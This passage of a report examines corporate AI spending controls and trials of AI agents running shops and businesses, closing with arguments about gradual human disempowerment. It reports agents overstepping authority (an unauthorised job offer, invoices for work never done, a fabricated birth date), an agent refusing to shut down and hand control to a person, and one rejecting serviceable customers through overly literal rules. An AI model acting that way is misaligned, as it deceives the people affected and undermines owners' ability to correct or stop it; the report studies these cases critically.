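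In August, Naga announced that costs were falling, and said Uber had achieved this without restricting access, by treating efficiency as "an engineering problem rather than a budget problem". The caps Uber had introduced only a few months earlier may also have helped.

Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that Uber's cost for 1,000 requests to the same model had fallen nearly 34 per cent from its April peak, and its cost per session had fallen 52 per cent from its June high. But total AI spending had been stable since April. At constant spending, a 34 per cent fall in the cost of a request pays for about 50 per cent more requests.

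Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks the bill down in a way that shows who can influence it:

cost = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A manager can limit the number of users and an engineer can keep a session short, but Uber got some of its savings from measures that no single engineer could have taken, such as a router that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model. Engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes, so Uber also began storing the text of a session for an hour instead of five minutes. Engineers can now see the running cost of a session on their screens.

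None of this shows whether Uber spends the right amount, since even a cheaper request wastes money if nobody needed the result. In May, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the rise in AI use with useful new features for customers.

### Rewards for using more

Meta had a similar but more extreme problem. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes an employee-built dashboard that ranked the company's 250 heaviest AI users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person accounted for about 280 billion of them. Some employees had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. The dashboard closed two days after The Information reported the token use.

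Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this result, because Meta could count tokens far more easily than useful work. Meta's mistake was unusual because it measured a cost.

### Allowances and exceptions

Huang and colleagues talked to more than 50 business customers about their AI budgets. Most set a hard cap, with amounts ranging from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at Workday and Stripe. Some companies also vary the allowance by role.

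| Company | Monthly allowance | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace manufacturer | $250 | Staff can request more, which was not always possible |
| Travel technology company | $200 for most staff | The company can raise it to tens of thousands of dollars, depending on seniority and role |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for seniors, most for data scientists | The manager has a conversation with the employee, who keeps access |
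| Uber | $1,500 per coding tool | The company considers requests case by case |
| Large American airline | A share of each project's expected revenue | The finance team decides how much revenue goes on expenses, including tokens |

At the travel company, whoever grants allowances above the standard $200 a month appears to control most of the budget. If all 1,500 employees spent the standard allowance, the total would be $3.6 million a year, but the company spends a little under $10 million. If these figures cover the same period, more than half of the money goes to people with larger allowances.

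The airline comes closest to Stein's internal capital market, because projects compete for funds and tokens compete with travel and contractors. Its finance team can take money from a weak project, whereas a per-employee allowance goes even to people with nothing worthwhile to spend it on.

The sample is not representative, because Huang and colleagues met many of these people at a technology conference. Huang and colleagues also sell forecasts of AI spending and expect it to keep growing. They blame the overruns at Uber and Meta on poor incentives and weak oversight, and think there were plenty of worthwhile uses for the money. Macdonald's doubts about the benefits to customers suggest the second claim is too confident. Most companies spend far less. The median customer of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, paid $136 a year per employee for AI, while those at the 99th percentile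 paid almost $90,000.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than any of these allowances would cover. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The median reached $2,400 a day in October, according to The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's November report. That fourfold rise in about two months matches the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users now use as much as $23,000 a day.

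These are list prices, which an outside customer would pay for the same use. At $2,400 a day, one researcher's use would cost that customer $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI runs its own models, so it pays for chips and electricity instead. It also gives up whatever else it could have done with the computing, which may be a lot when demand is high. The list price is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the researchers use, but it overstates what OpenAI spends if it includes a profit.

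OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would trade for agents. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. For a team of ten, that means preferring six people with agents to ten without. The question was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to choose which colleagues to lose.

Computing also moves easily between projects, so it is hard to control by restricting one of them. On 7 August, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Researchers found other uses for the computing, and allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. An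 executive who stops a project to slow the work down therefore also has to decide what happens to the freed capacity.

### Two budgets at once

Agents use people's review time as well as computing, and review time may be the tighter limit. In a hypothetical example, a team has $9,500 for computing and 40 hours of review time for the month, and plenty of two kinds of task. Each type A task needs $50 of computing and one hour of review, and nets $150 after computing costs. Each type B task needs $200 of computing and 15 minutes of review, and nets $100.

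| Choice of tasks | Computing used | Review hours used | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of A | $2,000 | 40 | $6,000 |
| 47 of B | $9,400 | 11.75 | $4,700 |
| 30 of A and 40 of B | $9,500 | 40 | $8,500 |

A manager who looks only at the computing bill will prefer A, which earns $3 for each dollar of computing, while B earns 50 cents. But a team that does only A runs out of review time with $7,500 of its computing budget unspent. A team that wants to top a usage leaderboard will choose B and earn the least. The team earns the most with a mix of A and B that uses all of its computing budget and review time.

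The example also shows which budget the team should increase. With 15 more hours of review and the same computing, it could do 16 more of A and four fewer of B, earning another $2,000, or about $133 per extra hour. With $750 more of computing and the same review time, it could do four more of B and one fewer of A, earning another $250 after paying for the computing, or about 33 cents per extra dollar.

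If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a dollar spent on review brings in about $1.22 beyond its cost, nearly four times the net return on a dollar of computing. This team's finance director would therefore be wrong to focus on token limits. More computing might be the better purchase for a team whose experienced reviewers are waiting for work. Companies are likely to notice a shortage of money before a shortage of attention, because they receive itemised bills for tokens but seldom for attention.

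### Agents that can spend

An agent uses computing whenever it works. It may also commit the company's money, such as when it orders supplies or rents servers. Suppose the invoice desk now lets its agents pay small bills as well as prepare them. Companies usually control spending by human staff through limits, approvals and separation of duties, and all three can apply to agents with some changes.

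An agent limited to $500 per payment could still make 20 payments of $450, so the desk also needs a limit on the total. If that limit is $5,000 a day and a person reads the log every evening, the agents can lose at most $5,000 before someone has a chance to notice. If the person reads it once a week, the agents can lose up to $25,000 over five working days. A company that wants to check the log less often can therefore keep the maximum loss the same by lowering the daily limit.

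Computing limits have a similar gap. Uber restricts each interactive session to 400,000 tokens, even with models that can handle a million, but an engineer can open another session. An agent that starts other agents should have to share one budget with them, since otherwise it could get around its own limit by delegating. It should also be unable to raise the limit itself.

Approvals work best when they are rare, because frequent requests cause approval fatigue. If a manager has to review 100 payments a week with a $500 threshold but only ten with a $2,000 threshold, the higher threshold may be safer overall, provided the total spending limit contains the damage from payments nobody reviews.

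Separation of duties means that the person who adds a supplier to the system cannot also pay it, so a fraud takes two people. Splitting the work between two agents gives less protection if both run on the same model, because the same forged invoice may fool both. The desk could have a person telephone the supplier to confirm any new bank details, or use a simple program that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts. The software must also enforce the separation, because a payment agent with an all-access token like the one at PocketOS could add a supplier and pay it, even if the organisation chart assigned those tasks to different agents.

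### When returns are not the test

Winner-picking needs a common scale on which to rank projects, and companies usually use profit. Suppose the team in the earlier example could also answer complaints from small suppliers, at $50 of computing and an hour of review each, with no measurable return. Each complaint would replace one task A and cost the team $200, made up of the $150 that A would have netted and the $50 of computing. The manager can calculate this cost, but deciding whether treating a small supplier well is worth $200 requires what Simon called a value premise.

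OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a larger decision of this kind. Most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements. An analyst could estimate how much the delay cost, but someone had to decide how much risk to other people the company should accept to avoid the delay.

The airline's rule makes such choices less visible. If an organisation allocates tokens by expected revenue, work that brings in no revenue gets none unless somebody makes an exception. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, described a different trade-off in May, when he said the company would slow hiring to put more money into AI (Tech Brew, 2026). That may pay off this year, but comparing this year's returns leaves out the experienced staff the company will lack later and the people it would have hired.

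### Central caps or local discretion

The best argument for a central cap is that the person who starts an agent benefits while the company pays. Even a conscientious engineer has little reason to stop after ten attempts if the eleventh costs them nothing. Headquarters can also see the total, negotiate prices and make technical changes like Uber's. A uniform rule also discourages lobbying, which Scharfstein and Stein predict will take up managers' time if every budget is negotiable.

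Local managers know more about what the computing is for. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains budgeting rules as a response to this knowledge being spread around the firm and held by people who may not report it honestly. The result is too little investment where capital is most productive and too much where it is least. A flat cap on tokens can have the same effect. If an extra $1,000 of computing earns $5,000 when one engineer uses it and $200 when another does, a $1,500 allowance for each will stop the first from spending more but still let the second spend at a loss up to the limit. Uber's separate allowances for each tool could also stop an engineer who uses only one tool, even though their allowance for the other is unused.

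Caps also encourage workarounds. At some companies, staff draft ideas in a Microsoft chatbot that does not count towards their limit, then use their tokens on a better model. This may be a sensible way to save tokens, but the extra time it takes can be worth more than the tokens saved. And if headquarters takes back whatever a team saves, the team has a reason to use up its allowance, much as the managers in Brusco and Panunzi's model lose interest in earning money for others.

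Agents also make winner-picking harder. If headquarters does best with a small and focused set of projects, it will do worse when every employee can start several projects a day. It can still set the total budget, a default allowance and a hard stop for agents that run unattended. Team managers are better placed to decide on exceptions, because they know whether anyone has time to check the extra work. An engineer whose colleagues already have a week's worth of code to review should probably not get more computing, however productive the agents look.

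Huang and colleagues describe the companies that use soft limits as the most mature. Their interviews do not compare what companies got for their money under soft and hard limits, so this is an opinion about good management. A company could test it by giving similar teams the same total budget, letting half the managers move it between people, and comparing how much finished work passed review.

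## Could AI agents take over purpose, authority and allocation too?

Giving team managers the final say over extra computing makes sense only while they judge such cases better than an agent would. Since 2025, several companies have tested how far agents can take over decisions about purpose, authority and allocation by putting them in charge of whole businesses. The agents have set prices, hired staff and recommended a dismissal. Most of these businesses lost money, and people made more of the important decisions than the publicity suggests.

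### A shop with an AI chief executive

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and when to reorder it, set prices and dealt with customers. People restocked the shelves. They had also decided the shop's purpose by instructing Claudius to make a profit.

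Claudius made a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic still thought AI middle managers were plausible, because many of the failures looked fixable and an agent only has to perform competitively with people at a lower cost.

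For a second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave them better tools, such as a stock list showing what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius also got a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

Under Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But it approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which offset some of the savings on discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

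One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. People wrote that rule, so part of the improvement came from upstream work by humans. People also kept control of purchases, because Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying.

Claudius remained bad at recognising who had the right to do what. It had no authority to hire anyone, but it offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on the chief executive's name, it announced that a member of staff had won the post, and the organisers had to reinstate Seymour Cash. Claudius and Seymour Cash were also ready to fix a price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

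### The manager that needed a reminder

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna had $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired staff after interviewing them by phone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes strategic questions it is unsure about to a "Board".

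In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human employee before. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning. People at Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, reviewed the final recommendation and carried it out.

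Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a risk that a human boss will sign whatever a better-informed agent proposes. At Andon Market, the agent, Luna, had the manager's title, but people remembered the rule, raised the question and made the decision final. Luna had more authority in routine matters. Moneywise reports that Luna changed the staff handbook after security cameras showed an employee using a phone during a quiet period.

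Having an agent in charge also left gaps in authority. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not complete the sale because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. By August the shop's balance had fallen to $61,200. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, blamed Luna's leniency, though any new shop also has to pay for fittings and stock before it earns much.

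Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent called Mona obtained permits and found suppliers, but spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month and took only $5,700 in sales. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they fell outside the text it could process at one time. Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), adds that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and that the baristas told it they could not cook them.

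*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. The dismissal two months later shows that this description is only loosely true. Lichtenberg also describes journalists testing another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which rejected a forged letter of authorisation and refused to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal may have been right, since a shop manager should not resign because a customer asks, but it would be much more worrying if the shop's owner had made the request.

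### Fifteen businesses and no profit

Newer models have not yet run a profitable business alone, at least over a few days. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a test that Andon Labs published on 5 December. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. They could advertise, take payments and start other agents, but were not supposed to get human help.

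| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little, and an owner who left the money in the bank would have done better than all 15 businesses. So a ranking by profit over 77 hours is a poor guide to who would make a good manager. New businesses often lose money at first, and somebody has to decide how much loss to accept and for how long. The losses do not include the cost of running the models.

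The rules required each business to deliver within 24 hours. Astra applied this so literally that it turned away paying customers, including some it could have served in time. In an earlier test with hardly any rules, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the goal of making as much money as possible. None earned any revenue in 72 hours. After email providers blocked one agent for sending too many messages, it billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The two tests used mostly different models, so they cannot show how much difference the rules made.

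Three days are also too short to test strategy. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates 500 days at a software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent divides money between advertising, research, customer support and computing capacity, and has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and complaints. Only three models ever finished a run with more than $1 million, and none made a profit consistently. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three, built up a large customer base, then became more passive and had no customers left midway through.

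A program that followed fixed rules did better than every model, but this doesn't show how a human chief executive would have done. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), a startup called Skyfall intends to buy a real company and give an AI authority to double its revenue, though people have chosen that aim.

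### Good work on somebody else's brief

Agents have improved much faster at finishing projects that people define for them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

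A client who gave Claude 100 such projects could expect about 41 acceptable results, but someone would have to identify them. The client would also have decided what to order. An agent might build the invoice desk an excellent display of match rates and pass this kind of test, even if the desk instead needed to know how long small suppliers wait to be paid.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends on delivery from responsibility that continues as other people respond and events change. Most freelance projects end on delivery, while looking after a purpose or a budget is a continuing responsibility. This difference may help explain how Claude Fable 5.2 could match professionals on two-fifths of projects and still lose money as a business owner. A high score on the index is therefore weak evidence that agents are good at open-ended responsibility, though this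 doesn't show that they will remain bad at it.

### Why a role might stay human

People may keep an upstream role because they do it better than agents, but this is probably the least durable reason. Lichtenberg reported that Petersson, speaking at a business conference in June 2026, estimated that agents could already replace the people who run a vending business, and could replace those who run a company like Walmart in perhaps two years and a healthcare provider in perhaps five. His company has an interest in such forecasts, and its own shops were losing money at the time. Still, the Remote Labor Index has risen, so it would be unwise to assume that agents' current weaknesses will last.

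The human advantage will probably last longest in decisions whose results take years to appear, because developers have less feedback for training agents. It may end sooner for computing budgets, where results arrive within days. Once agents outperform people, keeping people involved can do harm. Tang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people and AI tended to help when people outperformed the AI but often made results worse when the AI outperformed people.

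A role may also stay human because the law or other people require it, as with the ban on AI company directors. Some requirements are more mundane and call for a person's identity but not their judgement. In Andon Labs' test, agents had to give a date of birth to sign up for websites. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one.

Legal requirements can last for decades because legislatures seldom rewrite company law, but a government can repeal them, and a website can change its form at any time. Legal requirements also protect formal authority better than real authority.

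Finally, people may want to keep a role even if an agent would do it better. Members of a sports club may prefer to elect their own committee because they value having a say. This preference doesn't depend on how well AI performs, so it could last indefinitely. Keeping people in a role may cost money, though. If human management adds costs equal to 3 per cent of revenue, a company that would otherwise have a 10 per cent profit margin can afford it, but one with a 2 per cent margin would lose money unless its customers paid extra.

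The invoice desk has decisions of all these kinds, though the reasons often overlap.

| Decision | Main reason to keep a person | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing to spend on matching and how much on suppliers' queries | The manager may judge the benefits better | Agents learn to forecast the benefits more accurately |
| Whether to approve a very large payment | The bank wants a named person who can answer for it | The bank accepts an agent whose errors an insurer covers |
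| Whether small suppliers come before large ones | The owners want to choose how their company treats people | The owners stop caring, or can no longer afford the choice |

The case for keeping humans in charge is strongest for purpose, because purpose rests on what Simon called value premises. An agent might learn to predict what the owners would choose, but their wishes would still determine whether it was right. Even so, the owners might find its predictions good enough that they rarely choose for themselves.

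### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people direct them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

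The argument's first premise is that competition rewards organisations that delegate to AI when it is cheaper or better. Uber fits this premise, having slowed hiring and spent more on AI. The trials of agent-run businesses do not yet support it for decisions at the top of a company, since an owner who handed over every decision in 2026 would probably have lost money. But the premise only has to become true later, and the firms that delegate first will put pressure on the others to follow.

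As delegation spreads, people keep their formal roles but lose real influence. Bank staff who explain loan decisions they cannot change are already in this position. The opposite can also happen. In Luna's shop, an agent was nominally in charge, but people stepped in behind it. They could do this because several experts were watching one small shop, which would not be practical for thousands of shops.

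The last premise is that institutions stop depending on human participation. A company without staff faces no risk of a strike or a mass resignation. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence in one area make losses in others harder to reverse, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. They conclude that people might never regain their influence.

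Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which a market produces an extreme version of this outcome. AI can make either goods for people or more AI, and some machines tend to multiply faster than the rest. If buyers cannot perfectly tell these machines from well-behaved ones, the fast multipliers take over in every stable outcome. AI then produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Because the result depends on the machines being hard to identify, it is more a reason to invest in inspection than a forecast.

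### Can people still set the limits?

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can lose their jobs in an organisation without losing control of it. A retired shareholder does no work for a company but can still vote to replace its board. Voters can tax AI companies, require human approval for some decisions or forbid certain uses. A law that binds every competitor also removes much of the pressure to delegate, because a company that keeps people in charge no longer loses business to one that doesn't.

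Such limits work less well between countries, since a government may fear that its rivals will not adopt them. They also depend on people acting while they still have influence. Owners can also keep control while people in general lose it. If three shareholders direct a company of agents, humans are in charge of it, but the 1,000 people who used to work there have lost the influence that came from being able to refuse or leave.

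Another reply is that demand for human judgement may rise. If agents make it cheap to start a business, there may be many more businesses, each needing somebody to choose its aims and answer for it. The increase would have to be large to replace the lost jobs. If a town has ten companies with 20 managers each, and agents reduce the need to two per company, the town would need 100 companies to employ the same 200 managers. Those jobs would also last only as long as people did them better than agents, the law or customers required a person, or the owners wanted one.

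A third reply is that delegation is harmless if people can take the work back. That ability is partly a practical matter, and companies could test it. Petersson recommends that companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one, to see how close it is to replacing them. A company could also do the reverse and have its staff run one department for a week without agents. If the staff couldn't manage, the owners' right to switch the agents off would be much less useful in practice.
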